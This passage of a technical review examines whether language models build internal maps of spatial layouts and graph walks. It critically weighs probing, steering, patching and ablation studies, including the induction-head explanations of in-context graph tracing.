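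### Moving an object or pushing a word

Tehenan and colleagues then tried to change the model's answers by steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction for a relation, such as "above", and α sets the steering strength. They added the vector at the last token before the answer, asked the model where the object was, and counted an attempt as successful if the answer contained the right word. Steering worked in 446 of 600 attempts, or 74.3%.

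The table shows these results alongside a test of whether opposite relations point in opposite directions in layer 24. A cosine of 1 means one direction is exactly the reverse of the other.

| Pair | Opposition in the full space | Opposition after projection | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| above, below | 0.447 | 0.978 | 100%, 100% |
| left, right | 0.964 | 0.997 | 100%, 79% |
| in front, behind | 0.113 | 0.995 | 62%, 5% |

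Steering may have had trouble with this last pair because "in front" and "behind" were close to perpendicular in the full space, as measured by their cosine. They became opposites only after the projection, so the three-dimensional picture made the pair look much better organised than it was. Tehenan and colleagues suggest instead that the trouble arose because "in front of" is spread over several tokens. That explanation fits the results less well, since steering did far worse on "behind", which is a single word, and worked every time on "to the left of", which is also a phrase.

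The successes show that the vectors affect what the model writes, but not that steering changes an object's position in the model's representation of the layout. A vector that only made the word "above" more likely would pass the same test. Asking where the table is relative to the cup would distinguish these two explanations. If steering had put the cup above the table in that representation, the model should answer "below", whereas a vector that only made "above" more likely would produce "above" again.

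Researchers can also delete the direction a probe has found, instead of adding to it, and measure how much the model's performance drops. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits this method to Elazar and colleagues. The method can show that a model doesn't rely on information that a probe reads easily.

### Relations, positions and headings

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, set harder problems, in which the model has to infer the answer. They wrote three families of task in English, Chinese and Arabic:

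- In the relation task, one story puts B left of A, C behind B, D behind C and E right of D, and asks where E is relative to A. The answer is "behind".
- In the heading task, someone faces north and then turns several times. After turning right, left, around and right again, they face west.
- In the position task, a point starts at (0, 0, 0) and goes through moves, reflections, rotations and changes of scale, and the model has to say where it ends up.

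Each question had four options, and the model had to answer with a single letter without reasoning in writing. For each task and language, An and colleagues trained linear probes on 2,000 problems and tested them on 200 more. These are the English results, with R² from the best layer and accuracy as a percentage:

| Model | Relation R² | Relation accuracy | Position R² | Position accuracy | Heading R² | Heading accuracy |
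|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.37 | 49 | 0.40 | 62 | −0.01 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 0.31 | 50 | 0.17 | 56 | 0.00 | 23 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.38 | 4 | 0.39 | 2 | −0.01 | 2 |

The two Qwen models did equally well on the relation task and similarly on the position task, but the probes recovered positions much better from the instruction-tuned version. The probes also recovered positions better from that model in Chinese than in English (R² of 0.46 against 0.40), even though it answered fewer questions correctly in Chinese (53% against 62%).

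Llama scored 4%, far below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four letters. It probably began most of its answers with something other than a letter, which the scoring counted as wrong. We can therefore learn almost nothing from its scores about whether it used the layout information that the probes found.

### How far counting words would get

An and colleagues report no text-only baseline, but we can estimate one from their recipe for the relation stories. Suppose a probe subtracts the count of "left" from the count of "right", and does the same for the other two pairs. In the story about A to E, "left" and "right" cancel out and "behind" appears twice, so the probe correctly answers "behind" without tracking any objects.

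Other stories contain sentences that have nothing to do with the two objects in the question, because the recipe attaches each new object to a randomly chosen earlier one. A story has 6.5 sentences on average, and about 2.8 of them lie on the chain that links the two objects. Those 2.8 affect both the count and the answer, while the rest only add noise to the count. So the count should account for roughly this share of the variation in the answers:

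R² ≈ 2.8² / (2.8 × 6.5) ≈ 0.43

That is slightly higher than the 0.37 and 0.38 that An and colleagues got from the hidden states, so their scores are no evidence that the probes found something better than a word count, though they may have.

The position task has a different leak. The prompt lists the answer options, and the wrong ones are altered versions of the right one. In the published example, the wrong options are (2, 3, −1), (−2, 3, 1) and (2, −3, 1), and the intended answer is evidently (2, 3, 1). The four options average (1, 1.5, 0.5), which is half the right answer. If the probe read a hidden state that came after the options, it could recover the position by doubling their average.

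Neither shortcut works for headings. The options are always the four compass directions, so they contain no clue to the answer. Counting turns doesn't help a linear probe, because a right turn leads from north to east but from east to south. Heading is also the only quantity the probes failed to decode. This pattern would be expected if the probes depended on clues in the prompt, but it would also fit a model that tracks positions and not headings, which is how An and colleagues interpret it.

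### Features, patching and ablation

An and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for the parts of the hidden states that carry spatial information. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as "facing north". Only 12% to 18% of the spatial features for one family of tasks also appeared in another, and An and colleagues conclude that the model has no single spatial representation that serves all three families.

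This is weak evidence of fragmentation. They trained a separate autoencoder for each family, at whichever layer suited that family best, and two separately trained autoencoders can divide the same information into different features. The autoencoders were also very large for the amount of data. Each learned 114,688 features from 300,000 to 420,000 tokens, or about three tokens per feature.

To test causation, they used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. They changed one instruction in a position problem, for example from "move left" to "move right", and copied states from the altered run into the original. The answers shifted toward the altered path. The shift was strongest when the copied states came from layers 14 to 18 and very small when they came from the last layers.

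The shift shows that those states carry information that affects the answer. But a patched state includes everything that differs between the two runs, including the word "right", so the shift doesn't establish that the states represent position. The weak effect of late patches is also less informative than it seems, because the answer depends only on the final token's state in the last layer. Copying that state would reproduce the altered answer, so if late patches did almost nothing, they must have left out the final token, whose state by then contained the information needed for the answer.

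The paper also reports inconsistent probe results. In the text, the instruction-tuned Qwen model's R² for position peaks at about 0.25 near layer 16, but in the results table it peaks at 0.40 at layer 20. The table also lists layer 31 as the base model's best, although Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers.

The ablation results are harder to accept. Deleting the most important spatial features reportedly lowered accuracy by 14.5% on position problems and 29% on heading problems, while deleting other features had little effect. But the same model answered only 28% of the English heading questions correctly, so it could not have lost 29 percentage points. If the figure means 29% of the original score, accuracy fell to about 20%, whereas a model that had only lost track of its heading should still get about 25% by guessing. The probes had also found no trace of heading, so it is unclear what the deleted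 features contributed. They may have affected how the model chose an answer letter.

### Turns that are stated and headings that aren't

A second study of headings separates more clearly what the text states from what the model has to work out. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), the model reads about a person who turns on the spot two to five times. The text names the object in view after every turn except the last. The model must name the object now in view, or answer "unknown" if the person hasn't faced that way before. This is loop closure with headings instead of places. People got every question right, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on both images and text, averaged 49% when it answered immediately.

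Probes on the hidden states after each turn recovered the turn's direction and angle with over 99% accuracy in most layers, but were much worse at recovering which way the person now faced. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this heading became easier to decode through the first 20 layers and then harder. The heading signal was weaker in LLaMA2-7B, which had learned from text alone. Neural-network probes led to the same conclusions as linear ones, so the poor results for heading were probably not just due to the simplicity of linear probes.

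A probe's ability to read a stated turn almost perfectly is weak evidence that the model can combine several turns. The same should hold for the results from Tehenan and colleagues, where a probe reads "above" from a sentence containing the word.

Yang and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They reversed the last turn in the text and copied the activity of one head at a time from the altered run into the original run. A few heads in the later layers had most of the effect. Disabling those heads lowered accuracy sharply, but disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not. This comparison makes the result better causal evidence than the drop in accuracy alone would be.

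However, the heads' behaviour relates more to choosing an answer than to representing the scene. One head attended to every candidate object in the prompt, and two others focused on the candidate the model then named. Another favoured "unknown", and disabling it cut the share of "unknown" answers from 66% to 41%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model tracks the heading to some extent but fails to connect it to the object seen in that direction.

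### What remains after subtracting the text

*Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) compared its probe with a text-only baseline, which An and colleagues lacked. The researchers asked eight models trained on text and code to write programs that draw small pictures from prompts such as "a house on a hill". These prompts leave much of the layout open, so the researchers were probing for a layout that the model might have planned rather than one stated in the text.

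They trained a linear probe to predict a coarse map of the picture from the model's hidden states before it wrote any code. The map had 36 cells, and each cell's value was the share of the model's own attempts that drew something there. Averaging over attempts matters because a vague prompt has many good answers, so a single drawing would be an arbitrary target.

A probe given the hidden states predicted the map better than one given only the prompt's word counts. The gain in R² averaged 0.164 and was positive for all eight models. When Nedungadi and colleagues shuffled which hidden states went with which prompt, R² dropped to about zero.

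For two of the larger models, they then split the map into two parts. The first was the average layout that the other seven models drew for the same prompt, and the second was how the model's own drawings differed from that average.

| Model | Shared layout, from the text | Shared layout, from hidden states | Model's own layout, from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | 0.289 | 0.550 | 0.005 |
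| Gemma 2 27B | 0.293 | 0.573 | −0.005 |

The models' own layouts were consistent enough that a good probe could have predicted them with an R² of up to about 0.9, but they weren't detectable in the hidden states. So before drawing, a model represents the layout that any model would infer from the prompt, not the particular picture it will draw. Hidden states may also have predicted layouts better than the text did partly because they capture more of the language, since word counts can't distinguish "a circle inside a square" from "a square inside a circle".

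To test causation, they edited the program instead of the hidden states. They let a model's own drawing code run up to a certain point, then changed the next shape's coordinates to move it. This often led the model to keep drawing when it would otherwise have finished. The share that continued rose from 44% to 85% for GLM-4 32B and from 3% to 41% for Gemma 2 27B. The models evidently keep track of the coordinates they have written, but this doesn't show that they use the layout the probe found.

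### Layouts described in shuffled order

The best evidence so far that a model assembles a described layout comes from Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*. They placed objects on a grid and described every pair of neighbours, with the sentences in random order. They also varied which object came first, so "the ball is left of the plane" could become "the plane is right of the ball". This variation alone means that counting relation words is not enough to recover the layout.

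After the description, they listed all the objects again in a fixed order and read the hidden states there. This removes another clue, because neighbours on the grid tend to be close together in the description but not in the list. Their probe uses a matrix B to map the difference between two objects' hidden states into a smaller space:

δ = B(h₁ − h₂)

The length of δ should increase with the number of links between the two objects, and its direction should show whether one is left of or above the other. In the example layout from the start of this report, the bell should be closer to the cup than to the drum.

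The probe's distances for layouts it had not seen had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true distances in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B. For the kinds of relation, the correlation was about 0.5 to 0.7. These are peak figures across five kinds of structure, including spatial layouts, family trees and metro maps. A randomly initialised copy of the network scored about zero. Unfamiliar relation words such as "leftward of" lowered the scores slightly, while using new object names or adding objects lowered them much more.

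The distance score is the most interesting result because the text never gives the distance between unlinked objects. But a probe could get part of that score by recognising which pairs appear together in the text, since those are the closest. Distances measured in links would also fit a record of separate connections just as well as a set of coordinates. And a real map shouldn't depend so much on the objects' names, although the names may have affected how well the probe could read the map.

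The evidence that the model uses the layout is weaker. Llama tended to give the correct answer a lower score when the probe misjudged the kind of relation, but not when it misjudged distance. Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that adding a relation's direction to the hidden state of the correct object raised the probability of the right answer, and subtracting it lowered that probability. But each test looked at one answer at a time, as in the steering experiments by Tehenan and colleagues, so the intervention could have made that object a more likely answer without moving it on a map.

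### Editing one position and checking several answers

A better test would start with descriptions that use the same words for different layouts. On a grid where each relation covers one step, for example:

> The bell is north of the apple. The drum is south of the apple. The cup is east of the bell. The egg is east of the drum.

> The bell is north of the apple. The drum is south of the apple. The cup is east of the drum. The egg is east of the bell.

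Two texts can use every word equally often but put the cup north-east of the apple in one and south-east of it in the other, even though neither text states that relation. A word count can't distinguish these texts, so a probe that can must be picking up which objects each text pairs together.

The researcher would list the objects again after the description, as Diego-Simón and colleagues did, and read their positions from the hidden states before the model sees a question or any answer options. The test layouts should have new object names. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides a further control by shuffling the correct labels among hidden states taken from the same place in the text. A probe that only detects where in the text a state came from scores equally well with real and shuffled labels.

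To see whether the model uses these positions, the researcher would then move one object. With the apple at (0, 0), the cup in the first layout is at (1, 1). Suppose the researcher replaces its hidden state with one from a similar layout where the cup is at (−1, 1). The answers should then change as follows:

| Question | Original answer | If the cup has moved | If the edit only pushes "west" |
|---|---|---|---|
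| Where is the cup relative to the apple? | north-east | north-west | north-west |
| Where is the apple relative to the cup? | south-west | south-east | south-west |
| Where is the egg relative to the cup? | south | south-east | south-west |
| Where is the egg relative to the bell? | south-east | south-east | south-west |

The first question is typical of steering studies, but it can't distinguish between the two explanations. The second and third can, because moving the cup west puts the other objects further east of it. The answer to the last question should stay the same, since neither the egg nor the bell has moved.

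A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the description is still in the prompt and the model could work out the answer from it again instead of using the edited state. The researcher could prevent this by blocking attention from the question to the description, leaving only the repeated list of objects available. If the model still answered correctly with attention blocked but no edit made, the list's hidden states must carry the layout, and editing the cup's position there would fairly test whether the model uses it.

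## Does reading a random walk make a map form inside the model?

Graph tracing is a task with no relation words, such as "above" or "left", for a probe to pick up. The model reads only the names of the places on a random walk and has to predict where the walk could go next. With the apple, bell, cup, drum and egg from the earlier example, the text might be:

> apple bell egg drum cup bell apple bell cup drum

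The text gives no directions. It shows only which words can follow each other, and those words are neighbours in the layout.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced the task in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). They placed common, unrelated words at random on a square grid, a ring or a hexagonal lattice. The text was a random walk for the square grid and hexagonal lattice, and a series of randomly chosen pairs of neighbours for the ring. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned from ordinary text. Unlike models trained from scratch on walks, it could not store the layout in its weights, so any trace of the grid in its hidden states had to come from the prompt.

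After each word, the model gives a probability to every possible next word. Park and colleagues define accuracy as the total probability it gives to valid neighbours of the current word. For example, if the valid words after "bell" are "apple", "cup" and "egg", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, its accuracy is 0.8. On a 4 by 4 grid, a model that had learned only which sixteen words were in use, and spread its probability evenly over them, would score about 0.20. Llama reaches about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words.

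### A grid in the averaged hidden states

Park and colleagues looked for the layout by taking the 50 most recent words at each stage and averaging the hidden states for each word. They pooled several walks so that every word occurred. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the averages along the first two directions. This reduced vectors with thousands of entries to points in two dimensions.

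With enough context, the points for the sixteen words formed a recognisable grid in the later layers, with neighbours side by side. For one ring layout, the points for "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as the words' meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their places on the ring.

A picture can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured the Dirichlet energy:

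E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average hidden state for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar hidden states. It would also be low if all the words had nearly the same hidden state, but rescaling the states to rule this out gave similar, though noisier, results.

As the context grew, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues infer that the model first learns the structure, which then lets it make valid predictions. The timing fits this account but can't establish it, because a single process could change the hidden states first and improve the predictions a little later, without the predictions depending on the grid.

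In another experiment, Park and colleagues took the days of the week, which already form a ring in the model's hidden states, and put them in a scrambled order on a new ring. Llama's predictions at first followed the ordinary week, then switched to the new order. Yet the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. By then, the predictions followed a layout that was not the most prominent one in the hidden states.

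### The argument against memorisation

A model could do well at graph tracing by remembering which words had followed the current one and repeating them. Park and colleagues compared Llama with a simple memoriser that is always right if it has seen the current word before and always wrong otherwise. If each word in the context is a random draw from n words, the memoriser's expected accuracy after l words is

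p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

Park and colleagues also tried a version that must see a word twice. Neither version's curve fitted Llama's accuracy on a 25-word grid or a 50-word ring. Llama improved slowly at first and then much faster, which they took as a sign that it was doing something more interesting than memorising.

But the formula assumes perfect memorisation. With 16 distinct words, it gives an accuracy above 99% after 100 words of the walk, while Llama needs about 1,000 to reach 90%. On hexagonal lattices, Park and colleagues found that Llama generally scored below both curves. The comparison rules out flawless copying after one or two sightings, but slow or unreliable copying would also score below the curves. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeats the task with other models and treats such curves only as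 a guide to when copying becomes possible.

On larger grids, Llama also needed more context before its accuracy began to climb faster. Park and colleagues compare this to percolation, in which adding links to a network one by one suddenly joins most of it together, though they call the analogy loose. A copier would also need more context on a larger grid, because there are more transitions to see.

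### Induction circuits

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), a blog post for the ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes that Llama does copy, using a known mechanism. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described this mechanism in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If B came after A earlier in the text, certain attention heads predict B the next time A appears.

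The rule takes two kinds of attention head. In the walk above, they could work like this when the second "bell" arrives:

1. At "egg", a previous-token head has already added information about the word before it, "bell", to the hidden state.
2. At the second "bell", an induction head searches for an earlier position that carries this information and finds "egg".
3. The induction head copies "egg" into the prediction.

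The prediction is valid because words that follow each other in a walk are always neighbours. Once "apple" and "cup" have also followed "bell", the circuit can divide the probability among all three words. It needs no information about how the bell's neighbours relate to each other or to the rest of the layout.

To test this, Arditi ranked Llama's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they showed each behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Arditi then set the output of the top heads to zero and ran the model on walks over a 4 by 4 grid:

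| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | intact |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | gone |

The comparison with random heads shows that both kinds of head matter for this task in particular. Without the top induction heads, Llama still had a grid in its hidden states but did badly, so the grid alone is not enough for accurate predictions. This is a serious problem for the idea that Llama works out the layout and then reads off the neighbours. However, induction heads could be the part of the model that reads the grid, in which case removing them would produce the same result.

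Removing the previous-token heads destroyed the grid and stopped accuracy from rising with more context. Arditi concludes that the grid is a by-product of the first step in copying.

### How mixing neighbours makes a square

A previous-token head adds information from one word to the next. On a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so averaging over many occurrences of "bell" gives something like "bell" plus an average of its neighbours. Arditi writes this as

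v′ᵢ = vᵢ + (1/|N(i)|) Σ vⱼ

where vᵢ is the original vector for word i, N(i) is the set of its neighbours, and the sum runs over those neighbours. When Arditi gave the sixteen words random vectors and applied the formula once, a clear 4 by 4 grid appeared in the PCA plot.

A smaller case shows why. In the example layout, the bell, cup, drum and egg form a ring of four. Suppose their vectors start with length 1 and are all perpendicular, and leave out the apple:

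| Word | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| bell | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, ½, 0, ½) |
| cup | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (½, 1, ½, 0) |
| drum | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, ½, 1, ½) |
| egg | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (½, 0, ½, 1) |

Before mixing, the squared distance between any two words is 2, so the vectors contain no trace of the ring. After mixing, the squared distances are:

bell to cup: (½)² + (−½)² + (−½)² + (½)² = 1

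bell to drum: 1² + 0² + (−1)² + 0² = 2

The same holds for the other pairs. Neighbours are now at a squared distance of 1 and opposite words at 2, as the corners of a unit square are. The Dirichlet energy has halved from 16 to 8 (the formula counts each link in both directions). The calculation only mixed part of the neighbours' vectors into each word's vector, without working out positions or planning a route.

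A map-like picture and a falling Dirichlet energy therefore show that a model's hidden states reflect which words are neighbours, but not that the model has inferred the layout as a whole. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, hidden states that reflect neighbours might not even count as a learned world model, because a similarly simple calculation could recover the grid from the word pairs in the text.

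Arditi also found signs of mixing in individual hidden states. The hidden state for "math" tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the word before it, whether that was "plane" or "egg". If the plot showed only each word's position on a map, "math" should have stayed in the same place whichever word came before it.

Arditi tested only the grid, but the explanation should extend to Park and colleagues' ring. In a series of random pairs, the second word of each pair follows a neighbour, while the first follows an unrelated word. Over many pairs, the unrelated words add roughly the same average to every vector. PCA subtracts this shared average, so the ring should remain.

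### Why the grid appears late

One round of mixing doesn't fully explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, since previous-token heads are active from the start. Averaging over more words can't explain the delay in Park and colleagues' plots, because they averaged over the latest 50 words even when the context was much longer. Arditi acknowledges both this problem and the fact that real attention heads transform the information they copy instead of adding the previous word's vector unchanged.

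Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), two of whom worked on the original study with Park, give a fuller account in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. In their theory, attention at each layer averages over many earlier occurrences of the current word and its neighbours, not just the word immediately before. As the text gets longer, these averages converge, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k at position k. The next layer then averages the results again.

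Repeated averaging weakens patterns that change sharply from one neighbour to the next and leaves those that change gradually across the graph. In the ring of four, one round removes the pattern that alternates between high and low. The difference between the bell and the drum and the difference between the cup and the egg remain, and these are the two diagonals of the square. Larger graphs have more patterns, so the gradual ones take more rounds to stand out.

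The predicted patterns closely matched the first two principal components in Llama, including the way the grid narrows toward its edges. In the original study, Park and colleagues had proposed that the model searches for a good layout by minimising the Dirichlet energy. Yang, Tanaka and Hu argue instead that the energy falls because averaging removes the sharp patterns, and that it never reaches zero because the gradual ones persist.

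This explains how a grid could sharpen with context and depth without any search for a layout, but not why the heads attend to neighbours. Yang, Tanaka and Hu assume that attention combines four patterns: attention to the same word, to its neighbours, to all the words, and to the first token. These patterns account for over 70% of the attention connections the researchers examined in Llama.

The theory also predicts that the effect of small errors in the walk should fade. In a test with a 1% chance of a random jump at each step, Llama eventually stopped predicting invalid moves. This fits the theory, but a model that only copied earlier moves, favouring the most frequent next step, would also ignore rare jumps.

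### Does the grid affect the predictions?

A by-product can still affect what happens next, so the origin of the grid doesn't settle whether the model uses it. Park and colleagues tried to move the walker on the grid by changing the hidden state of the last word. They adjusted its first two principal components to match the average for another word, then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word:

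| Change to the hidden state | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
| First two components | 61% | 57% |
| First three components | 77% | 68% |

The components clearly affect the prediction, though Park and colleagues describe the causal evidence as incomplete.

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tried removing the grid instead. Ransome combined the main PCA directions from ten walks over the same arrangement of words and deleted three of them from the hidden states. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions left it at 89.7%. Removing the top 32 copying heads lowered it to 28%, and removing both the heads and the directions lowered it to 20%, about what an even guess over the sixteen words would score. Ransome concludes that the grid is part of how copying works, not just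 a side effect.

Both experiments rule out the strongest form of Arditi's claim, in which these directions have no effect on the task. But they don't show that the model uses the directions as a map, because the same directions also help tell the words apart. In the ring of four, the line from the bell to the drum after mixing equals the difference between their original vectors. Deleting the plane of the square would therefore remove what distinguishes "bell" from "drum", and a copier could no longer look up the right word's successors. Moving the bell to the drum's corner would turn its vector into the drum's, so a copier would look up what had followed "drum".

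Ransome's random directions don't control for this, because three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost nothing about the sixteen words. A better control would be to delete three other directions along which those words differ. If accuracy then stayed high, that would suggest the grid itself mattered.

Ransome also found that when the same words appeared in a new arrangement, the main directions barely overlapped with the earlier ones. This fits neighbour mixing well, since mixing predicts that the directions will change when each word gets different neighbours. If Llama instead placed each new word along a standard pair of directions for rows and columns, the main directions should have stayed much the same.

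Copying has not been shown to account for all of Llama's accuracy either. Without the top 32 induction heads, the model still scored about 0.40, twice what an even guess would get, and it continued to improve with more context. Weaker induction heads might be responsible, or the model might have another method. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar remainder in a related task. When the researchers removed all the induction heads they had identified, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, but one with 3 billion stayed above it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. Arditi's abstract states that induction circuits can fully explain the performance, but the ablations show only that these heads account for much of it.

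Llama may use the grid to choose the next word, but Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that models mostly fail to use such layouts for new tasks.

### Two layouts in one text

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama both copies and infers the structure of the graph. They gave it text that alternated between walks on a 4 by 4 grid and walks on a ring of sixteen. In one version, both layouts used the same words. They report that when the two kinds of walk were equally common, both shapes appeared in the hidden states, in sets of directions at right angles to each other. They argue that copying alone would have blended the shapes into one.

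They did not check this by running neighbour mixing on the combined walks. Principal components are at right angles by construction, so finding two shapes in different components would not by itself show that the model keeps the layouts apart. The energy measurement for the ring also doesn't show it becoming clearer with a longer context. Lower energy should mean a clearer ring, but the normalised value rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with a long one, a rise within the reported margin of 0.076.

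Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that Llama needed more context to learn the grid than the ring. They attribute this to the grid's greater complexity (24 links, compared with the ring's 16) and argue that copying should not depend on the shape of the graph. But a model that copies a move only after seeing it several times would also learn the grid more slowly, because any particular move from one word to another comes up about once every 48 steps on the grid and once every 32 on the ring.

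Their main causal test used activation patching. They ran the model on a grid walk and a ring walk that ended at the same word, then copied the final word's hidden state from the grid run into the ring run. A score of 0 means that the model still favours ring neighbours as before, and 1 means that it favours grid neighbours as strongly as in the grid run. The second measure covers only grid neighbours whose link with the final word had not appeared in the ring walk:

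| Layer patched | Shift toward the grid | Contrast for links absent from the ring walk |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | −2.81 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

Ordinary copying could explain the positive values in the last column, even though the model now favours links that its prompt never showed. The patched hidden state came from the grid walk, where those links had appeared. A walk of 1,400 words crosses each of the grid's 24 links about 58 times on average, so the model could have reached its answer in that run by copying. Patching the final word's hidden state as late as layer 30 of 32 largely transfers a finished prediction.

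Kowalyshyn and colleagues also steered the model by adding the average difference between hidden states from grid and ring walks. At the highest strength, this moved the preference 45% of the way toward the grid, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The difference therefore captures something specific to the two kinds of walk. Adding it was much less effective at promoting particular links that the prompt hadn't shown, where an inferred layout would have been most useful. The results are compatible with two mechanisms, but one could explain them.

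### Predicting transitions that the text never showed

A better way to rule out copying is to test the model on transitions missing from its context. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-2-27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, but only in the second of their two grid tasks.

In the first, the model read a walk of up to 1,024 words on a 6 by 6 lattice, followed by a five-word test walk. No four-word stretch of the test walk had appeared earlier. With a long context, Gemma scored valid neighbours well above other words. Including the whole test walk once, early in the context, made almost no difference, and Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't rely solely on copying.

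However, the individual transitions in the test walk weren't new. The lattice has 60 links, so a 1,024-word walk makes each one-way transition between eight and nine times on average. An induction circuit that matches only the current word would already have several examples to copy, and another should make little difference. This experiment shows that Gemma isn't just replaying long stretches of text.

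The second task used a 4 by 4 grid of hidden places, each with four related words, such as four animals or four foods. At every step, the walk moved to a neighbouring place and the text showed one of that place's words at random. Hosseini and colleagues kept certain words from following each other, but allowed other words from the same two places to do so. A text might never have "rain" right before "dog", but still have "snow" right before "dog" and "rain" right before "cat".

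Gemma still favoured valid neighbours on the missing transitions. Its preference for neighbours over other words was 2.2 standard deviations higher than with a short context, compared with 2.7 in the ordinary long-context test. Copying exact word pairs can't explain this, so the result is the best evidence in these studies that a model reading a walk does more than repeat transitions it has seen.

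The model could still be doing something much simpler than building a map. It already knows from training that rain is related to snow, and dogs to cats. It could learn that weather words lead to animal words and apply this to a new pair, without representing how the other fourteen places fit together. A more flexible form of copying might also help. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can use partial matches with earlier text, including matches that skip a word. If the word before "rain" had earlier been followed by "snow" and then "dog", such a circuit could retrieve "dog" even if "rain" had never preceded it.

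Hosseini and colleagues also measured the angle between successive steps in the path that the hidden states follow from word to word. In the middle layers, the path became straighter as the context grew, more so when the model gave valid neighbours higher scores. But if the hidden states traced positions on a map, the path should bend when the walk turns, so a straighter path does not depict the grid. The same straightening occurs in ordinary prose, so it seems to reflect the text becoming more predictable. Hosseini and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, so they can't say whether straightening improves the predictions.

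A cleaner test would use unrelated words on a plain grid. Early in a walk on the 6 by 6 lattice, many of the 60 links are still unused. To test whether the model had learned something about the layout beyond the links it had read, researchers could compare the probability it gives to a neighbour that has never appeared next to the current word with the probability it gives to an equally common word farther away. If the model favoured the neighbour, related meanings couldn't explain the preference, but researchers would still have to check whether partial matches with earlier text might.

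## Can a model use a layout it has inferred for a new task?

A walk gives a model many examples of how to predict the walk's next step. Someone with a map of the same places could also answer other questions, such as what lies two steps south of the apple. Lepori and colleagues tested whether language models can use the layouts they infer from graph tracing to answer such questions.

They call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in how the model responds there. Otherwise it is inert, even if a probe can decode it. A representation is flexibly deployable if it also plays a causal role in contexts unlike the one that produced it. Whether a representation is deployable or inert depends on the task. For example, the grid in Llama's hidden states could be deployable for continuing a walk, where patches by Kowalyshyn and colleagues changed the predicted word,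 but inert for every other question about the grid.

Lepori and colleagues used grids of 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 words, and lines of 16 and 25 words. The models read random walks on the grids, and randomly chosen pairs of neighbours for the lines. The open models were OLMo 2 13B and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. To check that a layout had formed, Lepori and colleagues measured Dirichlet energy, which looks at how close neighbours are, and a distance correlation, which compares distances for every pair of words:

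DC = corr(‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖, |xᵢ − xⱼ| + |yᵢ − yⱼ|)

Here hᵢ is the average hidden state for word i, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the word's place on the grid. The correlation is high when words that are far apart on the grid also have very different hidden states. The correlation generally rose as the text got longer, though in some cases the layout appeared early and then faded.

A high distance correlation doesn't require coordinates. In the ring of four from the previous section, neighbour mixing alone gives a correlation of exactly 1, because the distances after mixing are 1 and √2, and the true distances are 1 and 2.

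### A walk interrupted by a few tokens

In the first experiment, the models had to continue a walk under two conditions. In one, the walk was the start of the model's own reply, so the model could predict the next word immediately. In the other, the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, after several tokens marking the end of the message and the start of the reply.

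In tests by Lepori and colleagues, the models reliably named a valid neighbour when the walk was in their own reply, but did badly when it was in the user's message, even though the layout was equally clear in the hidden states. For each model and layout, the researchers used the text length, from 100 to 1,600 words, that gave the highest distance correlation. Using a standard length of 1,500 words didn't help.

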